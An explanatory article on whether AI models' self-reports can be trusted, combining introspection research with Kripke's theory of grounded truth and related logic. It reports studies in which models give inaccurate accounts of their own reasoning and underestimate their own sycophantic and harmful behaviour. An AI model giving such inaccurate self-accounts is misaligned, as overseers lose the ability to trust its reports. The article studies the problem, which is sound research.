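# Grounded and ungrounded self-reports in AI introspection and self-evaluation

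## What AI self-reports are and why they are hard to check

In AI research, a self-report is a statement that a model makes about its own states, processes, abilities or conduct. The models are mostly language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They constantly produce self-reports, for example that they do not know something, have double-checked a sum, or would refuse a certain kind of request. How far to believe these statements is an open question. Some of the work on it is experimental, and some draws on philosophy, including the logician Saul Kripke's 1975 account of when a sentence about truth has a truth value. Kripke wrote about sentences containing the word "true" and did not discuss AI, so applying his account to AI models requires a separate argument.

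Three self-reports will serve as running examples. A model ends a long conversation by writing, "I have answered all your questions honestly." Another model gives the boiling point of a compound and adds, "I am 80% sure of this answer." A third, shopping for a user, picks one of two printers and explains, "I chose this option because it was cheaper." The first report is about conduct, the second about confidence, and the third about the cause of a decision.

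Developers have practical reasons to want such statements to be reliable. They normally learn how a model behaves by testing it, but *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a model may meet in use. Developers may want to ask the model about the rest. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) adds that observation can also fail when the output is too long for a person to follow, the behaviour is too rare to catch, or the claim concerns reasoning that the model doesn't write out.

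### How a model comes to write about itself

A language model processes text by combining it with the model's weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay the same from one conversation to the next. It does this in a series of layers, producing intermediate numbers called activations, which depend on the text. If a model has anything like a degree of confidence or a reason for a choice at a particular moment, researchers would look for it in the activations.

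Much of this activity may be hard for the model to put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of activation patterns that Claude, the company's own model, can report on when asked. The paper finds that these patterns make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity and that Claude is less able to report on the rest.

The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. So the "80" in "I am 80% sure" was drawn at random, and the same activations might have produced a 70 or a 90. For this reason, *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of numeric self-ratings, uses the model's whole distribution over digits instead of the one digit drawn.

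The context contains the whole conversation so far, including the model's own words, and the model can reread it at each step. The model can also draw on activations from earlier in the text, so it can base a present report on a past internal state. But it doesn't have to, and rereading is often enough. For example, the context includes the prices of both printers. A model that has to give a reason for its choice can see that the chosen printer costs less and cite the price, just as a bystander could.

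In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, whether its sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the draw of tokens is) was high or low. The model cannot read that setting directly, but the temperature affects the words it generates, and it can judge how predictable those words look once they are in its context. With the temperature at 0.5, Gemini answered "relatively low" and cited the consistency of its recent responses. At 1.5, the same prompt produced a rambling denial that it had such a setting. One correct "low" is weak evidence, since a model that always answered "low" would also have been right. When the evidence is in the text, an attentive reader of the transcript can draw the same inference as the model.

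Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, the developer trains the model to act as an assistant with a name and a consistent manner. Both phases can teach a model what to write about itself. It learns general forms of self-description from the human text, and post-training can add specific sentences that the developer wants the assistant to produce.

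### Why a fluent report proves little

People often describe themselves in writing, such as when they explain why they bought the cheaper printer, say how sure they are of a date, or swear that they have been honest. A model trained to continue such text learns to write similar sentences, whether or not anything in its activations corresponds to them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, writes that this material gives models "a playbook" for acting like introspective agents, regardless of whether they are.

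Sometimes a model's self-report is clearly borrowed from human writing. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed in the last to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing before it replied. Comșa and Shanahan accept that other steps can be read charitably, since the rhymes in the opening lines, for example, did influence the rhymes that followed. They still judge that the whole account is most likely an imitation of how human writers talk about their work.

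Other false reports sound plausible. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) followed the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The paper suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the model may also have carried the one in a part that wasn't traced, but its account still leaves out the two paths that were found. A model that explains a choice with "Because it was cheaper" could likewise be giving the usual kind of good explanation for a choice it made some other way.

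A true report can be just as uninformative about whether a model has access to its own workings. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design for these systems). It may produce the phrase because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports a similar problem in experiments where models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. The models often succeeded, but simple classifiers given only the input text did as well or better, so the models could have succeeded without any access to their activations.

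A little probability shows how weak the evidence can get. What a report adds depends on the ratio of two chances: the chance that the model would give the report if it were true, and the chance that it would give the same report if it were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model ends 98% of its honest conversations and 95% of its dishonest ones with "I have answered all your questions honestly." The ratio is

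$$\frac{0.98}{0.95} \approx 1.03.$$

A user who initially thought the model was 90% likely to have been honest (odds of 9 to 1) should raise that to about 90.3% (odds of 9.3 to 1) after reading the sentence. The sentence is almost no evidence of honesty, however sincere it sounds. It would be good evidence if the model usually left it out after dishonest conversations, but the user can't find out whether this model does by rereading the sentence.

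Blandfort and Pawar tested how well models predict their own behaviour. They took nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and recorded how often each showed certain behaviours in nine tests. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of +0.04 with their behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to +0.24. But with the same questions, their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of +0.28 with their own behaviour. Any accuracy in the self-predictions therefore seems to have come from knowledge about AI assistants as a class.

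One test counted how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, estimated its own rate at 0% for every subject. For harmful behaviour, the models estimated their own rates at about 15 percentage points below those of a generic AI agent. Blandfort and Pawar asked for forecasts of tendencies, so their results don't show how well a model can report a present state or a choice it has just made. But the results are strong evidence against taking a model's general description of its own character at face value.

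Philosophers and AI researchers call the wider difficulty the gaming problem. As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the training data contain so many outward signs of mental life that the signs are no longer usable as evidence of it. The same model can equally well play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. Even a report that changes with circumstances may mislead. Prompts that would make a person anxious raise models' scores on anxiety questionnaires, and relaxation prompts partly lower them again, but a model could produce this pattern from learned associations between one kind of anxious talk and another.

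### Sentences with nothing to be right or wrong about

The difficulties so far concern reports that are true or false because of some fact, such as whether price made the difference between the two printers. For some sentences about truth, there is no such fact.

The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true," has been a puzzle since antiquity. If it is true, then what it states holds, so it is not true. If it is false, then what it states does not hold, so it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains why declaring it neither true nor false does not settle the matter: a sentence that is neither is still not true, which is what the liar sentence states.

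The truth-teller sentence, "This sentence is true", can be labelled either true or false without contradiction. If it is true, things are as it describes, and if it is false, they are not. Nothing favours either label. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, observed that sentences of this kind, though free of paradox, have "no determinate truth conditions".

A conversation with a chatbot can easily produce one. Imagine that a user asks, "Is your answer to this very question true?" and the model replies "Yes." If the reply is true, it is true; if it is false, it is false. A complete transcript would not settle which, and neither would a complete record of the activations, because the reply is about nothing except its own truth. (A reply of "No" would be a liar sentence.)

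"I have answered all your questions honestly" is normally easier to ground, because it refers to earlier answers about ordinary facts, such as boiling points and printers. But an honest speaker can be mistaken, so a person's honesty depends on whether the answers matched what the person believed. For a model, something in its activations would have to play the role of belief, and the answers would have to agree with it. The claim raises a further puzzle if it is meant to cover itself too.

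### Three questions and two senses of "grounded"

It helps to ask three separate questions about any self-report: is there a fact that would make it true, did that fact cause the report, and can anyone check without taking the speaker's word for it?

A self-report can be true even if the model did not produce it by examining itself. When a transformer model says it is a transformer, an outsider can confirm this from its design, but the model may be repeating a line from training. It is less clear what would make "I am 80% sure" true. The figure might describe a probability that the model computes internally, or it might mean that about 80% of the answers the model labels this way are correct. An outsider can test the second reading by counting correct answers, but this doesn't show what caused the model to write "80%".

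An experimenter can swap the printers' prices and run the choice again. If the model now picks the other printer, price probably did matter. That would support the model's explanation but wouldn't show how the model arrived at it. The model might still have composed the explanation afterwards from the price list, and then it would have given the same reason even if brand loyalty had decided the purchase.

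The word "grounded" has different meanings in discussions of the first question and the second. In Kripke's sense, a sentence is grounded if one can trace its truth value back to facts stated without the word "true". A claim about a boiling point is grounded, but the truth-teller sentence ("This sentence is true") is not. In research on AI introspection, the word concerns what causes a report. Lindsey asks whether a model's description of an internal state would change if the state were different, and Atkinson and colleagues ask whether the description arises from the process it describes.

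From here on, "semantically grounded" refers to Kripke's sense and "causally grounded" to the other. "I am a transformer-based language model" is semantically grounded but, if Lindsey is right about where the phrase comes from, causally ungrounded. A report is causally grounded when it depends on the state it describes. The truth-teller sentence, "This sentence is true," cannot be causally grounded because it describes no state apart from its own truth.

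## Kripke's account of grounded and ungrounded sentences

Kripke introduces his theory with a learner who speaks English but doesn't know the word "true". A teacher tells the learner to call a sentence true exactly when they would assert the sentence itself, and to deny that it is true exactly when they would deny the sentence. The learner already asserts "Snow is white", so they can now say that "Snow is white" is true. The rule doesn't immediately settle the claim that something in the New York Daily News of October 7, 1971 is true, because that claim already contains the new word. But if "Snow is white" appeared in that day's paper, the learner can conclude that something in the paper is true, and can then call that conclusion true as well. Kripke proposes that the grounded sentences are the ones that eventually get a truth value in this way.

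In 1975, the standard treatment of truth came from the logician Alfred Tarski. He had proved that a language with ordinary two-valued logic cannot contain its own word for "true" if it is rich enough to describe its own sentences. Logicians therefore worked with a series of languages, each with a truth word that covers only the sentences of the language below. Kripke objected that English has a single word "true" and that speakers don't attach a level to it. He wanted one word that applies even to sentences containing it, and he accepted that some sentences would then be neither true nor false.

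### Building up "true" in stages

Kripke starts with a language that lacks the word "true" and in which every sentence has a truth value, determined by facts about things such as snow or numbers. He then adds the phrase "is true" and interprets it with two sets that do not overlap. The extension, $S_1$, contains the sentences that "is true" is true of, and the anti-extension, $S_2$, contains the things it is false of. For a sentence in neither set, "is true" is undefined.

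Longer sentences can now have parts without a value, so Kripke needs rules for combining them. He uses the strong three-valued rules of the logician Stephen Kleene:

- "Not A" is true if A is false, false if A is true, and otherwise without a value.
- "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, whatever the status of the other. It is false if both parts are false, and otherwise has no value.
- "A and B" is true if both parts are true and false if at least one part is false. Otherwise it has no value.
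- "Every" works like a long "and", and "some" like a long "or". A single false instance is enough to make an "every" sentence false.

Kripke insists that "undefined" is not an extra truth value. He compares it to a convention for expressions that don't name a number, which nobody would call a change in arithmetic.

At stage 0 both sets are empty, so "true" applies to nothing. The rules still give every sentence without the word its usual value. For stage 1, everything that came out true at stage 0 goes into the extension. Everything that came out false goes into the anti-extension, together with anything that isn't a sentence at all, such as the city of Paris. The same step then leads from each stage to the next:

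$$\phi(S_1, S_2) = (S_1', S_2'),$$

where $S_1'$ contains the sentences that are true when $(S_1, S_2)$ interprets "true", and $S_2'$ contains the false ones and the non-sentences.

Here is how six sentences fare. A dash means that the sentence has no truth value at that stage.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Paris is the capital of France | true | true | true | true |
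| (b) 7 × 8 = 54 | false | false | false | false |
| (c) a is true | – | true | true | true |
| (d) c is true or e is true | – | – | true | true |
| (e) e is true | – | – | – | – |
| (f) f is not true | – | – | – | – |

Sentence c has no value until stage 1, when a enters the extension. c itself enters the extension only at stage 2, so d has no value until then. At stage 2 the first half of d is true, and the rule for "or" makes the whole sentence true even though e has no value. Sentence e, a truth-teller, could get a value at some stage only if it were already in one of the two sets. It starts in neither, so it never gets one. The liar sentence f never gets a value for much the same reason. "f is true" has no value, so its negation has none either.

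At stage 3, d joins the extension. Applying the step again gives the same two sets, $\phi(S_1, S_2) = (S_1, S_2)$, so this stage is a fixed point for the six sentences. Stage 2 is not a fixed point, because d is true there but "true" does not yet apply to it. At a fixed point, a sentence and the claim that it is true always have the same status, which is why Kripke can describe the result as a language that contains its own truth predicate.

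The procedure works only if a sentence that gains a truth value at one stage keeps it at every later stage. Kleene's rules ensure this. If the two sets grow and lose no members, any sentence that already had a value keeps it. For example, an "or" sentence with one true half stays true whatever value the other half receives. Kripke calls this property monotonicity, and the rest of his argument depends on it. Both sets are empty at stage 0, so stage 1 can only add to them. By monotonicity, stage 2 can then only add to stage 1, and so on.

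If the rule for "not" instead counted "f is not true" as true whenever f had no value, f would never settle on a value. It would be true at stage 0 and enter the extension at stage 1, which would make "f is not true" false there. At stage 2 f would be true again, and so on.

The six sentences need only a few stages, but a richer language needs infinitely many. Take the series that begins with "Snow is white", continues with the claim that this sentence is true, then with the claim that the second sentence is true, and so on without end. Each member gets its value one stage after the member before it. The general claim "Every sentence in this series is true" has no value at any finite stage, because some members are always still waiting. Kripke therefore adds a stage after all the finite ones, called $\omega$, and pools everything decided so far. He does the same at every later stage $\lambda$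 that has no immediate predecessor (a limit stage):

$$S_{1,\lambda} = \bigcup_{\alpha<\lambda} S_{1,\alpha}, \qquad S_{2,\lambda} = \bigcup_{\alpha<\lambda} S_{2,\alpha}.$$

The general claim comes out true at stage $\omega$, and the steps continue from there through $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and beyond.

The process has to stop because each stage before the end adds at least one new sentence to the two sets, and the language has only a fixed stock of sentences. It stops at the least fixed point. Every other fixed point gives the same truth values to the sentences that the least fixed point decides. Kripke defines a grounded sentence as one that has a truth value in the least fixed point, and its level as the first stage at which it has one. In the example, a and b have level 0, c has level 1 and d has level 2, while e and f have no level.

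A sentence can be ungrounded even if it never refers back to itself, directly or through other sentences. Kripke mentions an infinite series in which each sentence states only that the next one is true. Tracing the references leads only to more sentences about truth, never to a fact about anything else.

### Telling truth-tellers from liars

Neither e nor f gets a truth value in the least fixed point. To tell them apart, Kripke starts the construction from other initial assignments. If e is in the extension at stage 0, then "e is true" comes out true, so e stays in the extension and the construction reaches a different fixed point in which e is true. Starting with e in the anti-extension leads to a fixed point in which e is false.

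The same method does not work for f. If f starts in the extension, "f is not true" comes out false, so f has to move to the anti-extension. There it comes out true, so it has to move back. No fixed point gives f a truth value, and Kripke calls such sentences paradoxical. The truth-teller is ungrounded but not paradoxical.

Some ungrounded sentences can consistently be true but not false. Kripke's example is a sentence g, which states that either g or its negation is true. Supposing that g is true leads to no contradiction. If g were false, its negation would be true, which would make g true as well. Yet g gets no value in the least fixed point, because neither half of it can be decided before g is.

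Kripke calls a fixed point intrinsic if no other fixed point conflicts with it on the truth value of any sentence, and a sentence has an intrinsic truth value if some intrinsic fixed point gives it one. By this test g is intrinsically true. "Either e is true or e is not true" is true in some fixed points and false in none, but it has no intrinsic truth value under Kleene's rules. It has a value only where e has one, and any value for e conflicts with some other fixed point.

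Kripke thought the least of the many fixed points was probably the most natural model of truth, but he declined to make a firm recommendation. Kremer and Rivello (2023), in *Notes to The Revision Theory of Truth*, report that Kripke later sided, in correspondence, with the philosopher Michael Kremer, who held that the rule given to the learner exhausts the concept of truth, so it is a mistake to single out one fixed point as correct. Grounded sentences have the same value in every fixed point, so this dispute does not affect the truth value of a model's self-report if the report is semantically grounded.

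### Why the wording cannot settle it

Readers cannot always spot an ungrounded sentence from its wording. The truth-teller and the liar sentence look peculiar, but Kripke's main examples look normal. They come from the Watergate scandal, which had ended Richard Nixon's presidency the year before the paper appeared.

Suppose Jones asserts, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false." Normally one would check this by listing Nixon's assertions and counting the false ones. But suppose that they divide evenly into true and false, except for one in which Nixon asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and that Jones has said nothing else about Watergate. If Jones's assertion is true, Nixon's remaining assertion must be false, which means that Jones's only assertion is not true. If Jones's assertion is false, Nixon's remaining assertion must be true, which means that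 Jones's assertion is true. Both sentences are therefore paradoxical, although neither speaker has said anything odd and both may be unaware of the problem.

Kripke's second pair involves Nixon and John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified against him. Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about what Dean says. Each man intends his statement to cover the other's. In Tarski's series of languages they cannot both succeed, because a truth word applies only to sentences of a lower level. If one statement is on a higher level, only that one can cover the other, and if both are on the same level, neither can.

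In Kripke's construction, the answer depends on what else the two men have said. Suppose Dean has made at least one true statement about Watergate, with level $\alpha$. Then Nixon's sweeping statement is false, at level $\alpha+1$ or earlier. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is false, Dean's statement is true, but its level is higher than Nixon's because one has to settle Nixon's first. If Nixon has said something else that is true, Dean's statement is false. If neither man has said anything else about Watergate, the process of assigning truth values to their statements cannot start. One could then consistently hold that Dean is right and Nixon wrong, or the reverse, so the two statements together behave like a truth-teller.

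A sentence's level also depends on circumstances. "Everything on this list is false" has level 14 if the list consists of false sentences of levels 2, 4 and 13, but a different list could give it a different level. In Kripke's account, these circumstances determine the level, so the speaker does not need to choose one in advance.

Kripke concludes that ordinary talk about truth is risky. Whether a sentence is grounded usually depends on what people have said, so no test of form or meaning can separate the grounded sentences from the ungrounded ones. His example is a story about Bertrand Russell, who is supposed to have asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and to have regarded Moore's "No" as the only falsehood Moore ever uttered. Russell, though an expert on paradoxes, did not notice that if everything else Moore said was true, the "No" was paradoxical rather than simply false.

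The same thing could happen with two AI models that review each other's work. Suppose each reports that everything the other has claimed about a software bug is false. If they have made other claims about the bug, both reports may well have ordinary truth values. If they haven't, both reports are ungrounded, like Nixon's and Dean's statements when neither has said anything else. A filter that searched self-reports for suspicious phrases would miss this difference, since the words are the same in both cases. One needs the transcripts to tell whether such a report is semantically grounded.

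### What the language cannot state about itself

Kripke's construction never makes the truth-teller true, yet the sentence "The truth-teller is not true" has no truth value in the least fixed point. This is because "The truth-teller is true" has no truth value there, and negating a sentence without a truth value gives another sentence without one. The sentence "The truth-teller is not true" would be true in a fixed point where the truth-teller is false, but making the truth-teller false is an arbitrary choice. No fixed point makes the liar sentence false, so "The liar sentence is not true" is not true in any of them.

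This is the main objection to the theory, and Kripke raises it himself. The truth-teller never gets called true, but the learner, he writes, cannot express this by saying that it is not true, because the original rule allows the learner to deny that a sentence is true only when the learner would deny the sentence itself. To describe what the construction leaves out, a speaker needs a second, richer language for talking about the first. Kripke had set out to avoid Tarski's series of languages, and he concedes that its "ghost" remains. He argues that words such as "grounded" and "paradoxical" belong to philosophers who reflect on language, so a model of everyday speech does not need them.

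Kripke also considers a repair he calls closing off, which starts from a fixed point and makes "true" false of every sentence outside the predicate's extension. "The liar sentence is not true" then becomes true, as common sense suggests. But this sentence is the liar sentence itself, so it is true in the new language even though that language's word "true" does not apply to it. The word therefore no longer means truth for its own language, and one still needs a second language to describe the first.

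Later work has only partly closed the gap. Wintein (2011), in *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate*, proves that a language can contain liar sentences and also truly state that they are ungrounded. The proof requires that no sentence apply the word "ungrounded" to itself, so the language cannot express "This sentence is ungrounded or false". Ford (2026), in *Inhabiting Kripke's truth via a working paracomplete formal arithmetic*, develops a computational version of Kripke's account, comparing grounded sentences to computations that finish with an answer and ungrounded ones to computations that run forever. The comparison suits finite systems best, because Kripke's rule for "every" can require infinitely many checks, which no program could complete. Ford deliberately leaves aside the strong sense of "not true" that would cover ungrounded sentences, and only speculates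 that it might be defined through what the system cannot prove.

The objection is only a limited problem for judging AI self-reports. A researcher who classifies a model's "Yes" as ungrounded does so from outside the model's statements, as the classifier does in Kripke's own explanation. The difficulty returns if the model must classify the sentence it is writing.

### Supervaluation, dependence and revision

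Kripke notes that his construction works with any monotone scheme, not only Kleene's rules. One alternative is supervaluation, which counts a sentence as true if ordinary two-valued logic makes it true under every way of filling in the missing cases of "true". Under supervaluation, "Either the liar sentence is true or it is not" is grounded and true, although neither half is. The choice of scheme therefore affects which sentences count as grounded, but every sentence that Kleene's rules decide keeps its value under supervaluation. Logicians still work on this option, and *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) takes it as a starting point.

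Two rival accounts change more than the rules for gaps. Leitgeb's *What Truth Depends On* (2005) keeps classical logic and determines which sentences are grounded before asking which are true. A sentence depends on a set of sentences if any two candidate extensions for "true" that agree about the members of that set give the sentence the same truth value. The grounded sentences are those that depend, directly or through others, only on facts that don't involve truth. Schindler's *Axioms for Grounded Truth* (2014) points out that this definition leaves some "or" sentences ungrounded even though one half is plainly true. Sentence d in the table is an example, because it depends partly on the truth-teller e. Meadows's *Truth, Dependence and Supervaluation* argues that Leitgeb's definition is incomplete and shows that, once repaired, it is equivalent to a version of Kripke's supervaluation option.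 The revision theory, which Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta devised independently and Gupta developed with Nuel Belnap, has no gaps. It starts with a guess about which sentences are true and revises the guess repeatedly. The liar sentence changes truth value at each revision, while the truth-teller keeps its initial value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* gives a case that favours this approach. Suppose the first of three sentences states that the second or the third is true, the second that the first is true, and the third that the first is not true. Whatever the initial guess, three revisions make the first two true and the third false, which matches informal reasoning. On most versions of Kripke's approach, none of the three gets a truth value.

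### How language models handle circular truth claims

The three sentences in the last example refer to one another in a circle, but they have exactly one consistent assignment of truth values. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) tested whether language models can tell such systems from real contradictions. In a small example from the paper, A claims that B is true, B claims that C is false, and C claims that A is false and B is true. Of the eight possible combinations of truth values, only one is consistent, with A and B true and C false. Following the references step by step, as in Kripke's construction, never gives any of the three a truth value, because each one's truth depends on another's. When a model reports a contradiction in such a system, Bae calls the supposed contradiction a phantom paradox.

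Bae built 144 systems of four to six utterances. The main analysis used the 56 that had exactly one solution and a matched version that preserved it. The models had to label one utterance in each system as true, false, underdetermined (if its truth value differed between solutions) or inconsistent (if the system had no solution). "Inconsistent" was always wrong in these 56 systems, and it could not stand for Kripke's "neither" because the instructions ruled out any third truth value.

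Each circular system had a grounded twin with the same solution and nearly the same wording. Bae made it by replacing the references that closed the circle with plain truth values. A constraint twin expressed the same logical conditions as formulas about named variables, without mentioning truth. The table gives the share of answers in which each model wrongly reported an inconsistency.

| Model | Circular systems | Grounded twins | Constraint twins |
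|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 5% |

On average, the error was 31.0 percentage points more common on circular systems than on their grounded twins (95% confidence interval 25.9 to 36.2), and 36.4 points more common than on constraint twins. The models differed a lot. Llama-3.2-11B reported contradictions in nearly half of the grounded twins too, and its difference of 11.6 points could be due to chance.

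Models might also do worse on circular systems because the text is unfamiliar. To test this, Bae compared each circular system with a grounded version to which the same model assigned about the same probability, and found a difference of 37.1 points. This control is only partly independent of the comparison with the grounded twins, since the selected version was the twin itself in 159 of the 171 matched cases. But the models assigned slightly higher probability to the circular prompts than to the twins, which counts against this explanation even without the control.

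Difficulty doesn't explain the result either. The models labelled only 18% of the constraint twins correctly, against 32% of the circular systems and 72% of the grounded twins, but when they got a constraint twin wrong, they most often called it underdetermined. The word "true" also doesn't seem to be the cause. When Bae rewrote the puzzles to be about registers that were on or off, the gap between circular systems and grounded twins was 32.1 points, compared with 29.9 in the original wording.

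The experiment bears on the dispute between Kripke's theory and the revision theory. In 15 of the 56 systems, repeated revision reaches the same answer from every starting guess, although Kripke's construction leaves every utterance undecided. If the models' verdicts followed revision, the models should rarely have called these systems inconsistent. Gemma still did so 57% of the time, against 63% for the other circular systems and 4% for the grounded twins. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen showed the same pattern at lower rates. The verdicts seem to depend on whether the references lead back to something settled, which is close to Kripke's notion of groundedness.

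In the main puzzles, though, every circular system was also ungrounded, so those puzzles can't show which property matters. Bae separated the two in a smaller set of ordinary English sentences that all referred to themselves. The models called the ungrounded sentences inconsistent 23.4 points more often than grounded ones with the same classical truth value. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference was much larger for false sentences (37.5 points) than for true ones (9.4 points), and the set had only 16 groups of related wordings.

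Bae also looked for the answers in the models' activations, using a pattern that separates true from false statements about arithmetic. The pattern gave some indication of the queried utterance's value in grounded twins but was no better than chance in circular systems. It did barely better in constraint twins, yet the models seldom reported a contradiction there, so the lack of an internal answer cannot by itself explain the phantom paradoxes.

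Individual verdicts were unstable. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 labels stayed the same, though the average gap remained about 30 points. The study covered four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and used a single prompt format, so the error rates probably don't carry over to the strongest models of late 2026. It didn't test introspection, because the utterances belonged to invented speakers, but a model needs the same skill to judge interrelated claims about its own truthfulness. These models had little of that skill. They called 64% of the contradictory circular systems inconsistent, but also 43% of those that had a solution. By the reasoning used earlier for "I have answered all your questions honestly", a verdict of "inconsistent" multiplies the odds of a real contradiction by only about 1.5.

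Rewriting the puzzles as constraints made phantom paradoxes rare, but the models then recognised only 16% of the real contradictions. Bae suggests that a model could translate the puzzles and a separate logic program could solve them.

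## When a speaker says that it always tells the truth

Moore could have answered "Yes" when Russell asked whether he always told the truth, but he said "No". The encyclopedia article *G. E. Moore* quotes Russell as believing this to be "the only lie he ever told". But if all of Moore's other statements were true, the "No" is paradoxical. If it is true, Moore has made a false statement, which can only be the "No" itself. If it is false, then Moore has made a false statement, as the "No" claims, so it is true.

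Under the leading theories of truth, an honest person can't truly say "I always tell the truth", even though "Yes" looks like the safe answer when someone asks. The philosopher Stephen Yablo (2015), in *Knights, Knaves, Truth, Truthfulness, Grounding, Tethering, Aboutness, and Paradox*, thinks that an honest person ought to be able to assert their own honesty. He suggests that Russell may have thought something similar when he considered Moore's answer to this question. On that reading, Moore was mistaken to say "No" because "I always tell the truth" would have been true.

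The logician Raymond Smullyan wrote puzzles in which everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. In one of them, a stranger asks A which kind he is but can't make out the answer. B says that A called himself a knave, and C says that B is lying. Nobody in these puzzles can say "I am a knave", because a knight would be lying and a knave would be telling the truth. So B is a knave and C is a knight. A must have called himself a knight, but he could be either, since a knave would say the same.

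Yablo considers a variant in which B reports that A called himself a knight. B seems to be a knight, because A would call himself a knight in either case, truly if he is one and falsely if he is a knave. This reasoning relies on the questionable assumption that a knight who claims always to tell the truth is speaking truly.

### Why the claim gets no truth value

Suppose Moore truly says that ice is cold and that Jello isn't hot, and his only other statement is "Everything I say is true," which Yablo calls the truthfulness-teller. It amounts to three claims joined by "and": the statement about ice is true, the statement about Jello is true, and the truthfulness-teller is true. In Kripke's construction, the first two claims become true at stage 1. The third can't get a truth value until the truthfulness-teller has one, but the truthfulness-teller can't become true until all three claims are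 true. It therefore has no truth value in the least fixed point. Even a million more true statements wouldn't change this, because the truthfulness-teller would still depend on its own truth.

The truthfulness-teller can consistently be either true or false. If it is true, then everything Moore says is true, as he claims. If it is false, then Moore has said at least this one false thing, which is enough to make it false. The truth-teller sentence, "This sentence is true", can also consistently have either truth value.

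Yablo goes through several other theories, including those of Tarski, McGee and Field, and finds none on which Moore could truly declare himself honest. In Gupta's version of the revision theory, the truthfulness-teller stays true after some initial guesses about which sentences are true, but not after others. Herzberger's version begins with the guess that no sentence is true. The truthfulness-teller is false at the first revision because Moore's statements aren't yet counted as true, and it stays false at every later revision because it still isn't counted as true itself.

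Yablo separates two puzzles about the truthfulness-teller. One is why it seems better off than the truth-teller, although it claims more. The other is why it seems simply true.

### Leaving the claim out of its own scope

An obvious fix is to take Moore to mean "Everything else I say is true." This narrower claim is semantically grounded and, given the facts about ice and Jello, true. This reading would also explain why the truth-teller seems more defective than Moore's claim, since the truth-teller would be about nothing if it excluded itself.

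Yablo rejects this repair because it changes what Moore means. "Everything I say is true, with the possible exception of this very claim" sounds to Yablo like something a trickster would say. Moore wants his declaration of honesty to be as reliable as the rest of what he says. Yablo also considers weakening "true" to something like "true as far as it can be evaluated". On that reading, a speaker who had said only liar and truth-teller sentences could truly make Moore's claim, which seems wrong.

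The objection is a persuasive account of what Moore means. It matters less to a listener who only wants to know about the other statements, because the narrower claim covers all of them. A developer who wants a checkable statement from a model would do better to ask for that claim.

Whether a claim covers itself can also depend on what prompted it. If a model ends a conversation with "I have answered all your questions honestly" without being asked, the claim doesn't cover itself because it isn't an answer to a question. If the user had asked, "Have you answered all my questions honestly?", the same sentence would be one of the answers it covers.

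### Dependence trees and tethering

Yablo's own solution keeps the claim as it stands and looks more closely at what it depends on. He draws this as a tree. Each entry in the tree is a sentence paired with a truth value, and beneath it are the entries that would give it that value:

- Beneath "P is true", taken as true, comes P, taken as true. If the upper entry is taken as false, so is the lower one.
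- Beneath a negation comes the sentence it negates, with the opposite value.
- Beneath an "every" sentence taken as true come all its instances. If it is taken as false, one counterexample is enough, and the person drawing the tree chooses which.
- A branch stops at a simple sentence without the word "true", such as "Ice is cold". If the sentence really has the value in the entry, the branch has ended in a fact.

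A sentence is grounded and true if one can draw a tree, with that sentence taken as true at the top, in which every branch ends in a fact. This gives the same result as Kripke's least fixed point, and Yablo cites his earlier paper *Grounding, dependence, and paradox* for the equivalence. *Graph-theoretic analysis of the semantic paradoxes* later built on these trees by unfolding a diagram of a sentence's references into a tree of this kind, and its definition of a paradoxical sentence agrees with Kripke's.

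The truth-teller has two trees, each a single line that never ends. In one, the sentence is true because it is true, and in the other it is false because it is false. In the truthfulness-teller's tree for "true", the top entry has three entries beneath it: the statement about ice, the statement about Jello and the truthfulness-teller again. The same three appear beneath each repeat of the truthfulness-teller, so that branch never ends, but the branches for ice and Jello each end in a fact.

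The tree for "false" needs a counterexample. The statements about ice and Jello are both true, so the only remaining candidate is the truthfulness-teller itself, and the tree is a single endless line with no facts in it. It takes Yablo four attempts to turn the difference between the two trees into a definition of a kind of truth that doesn't require full groundedness.

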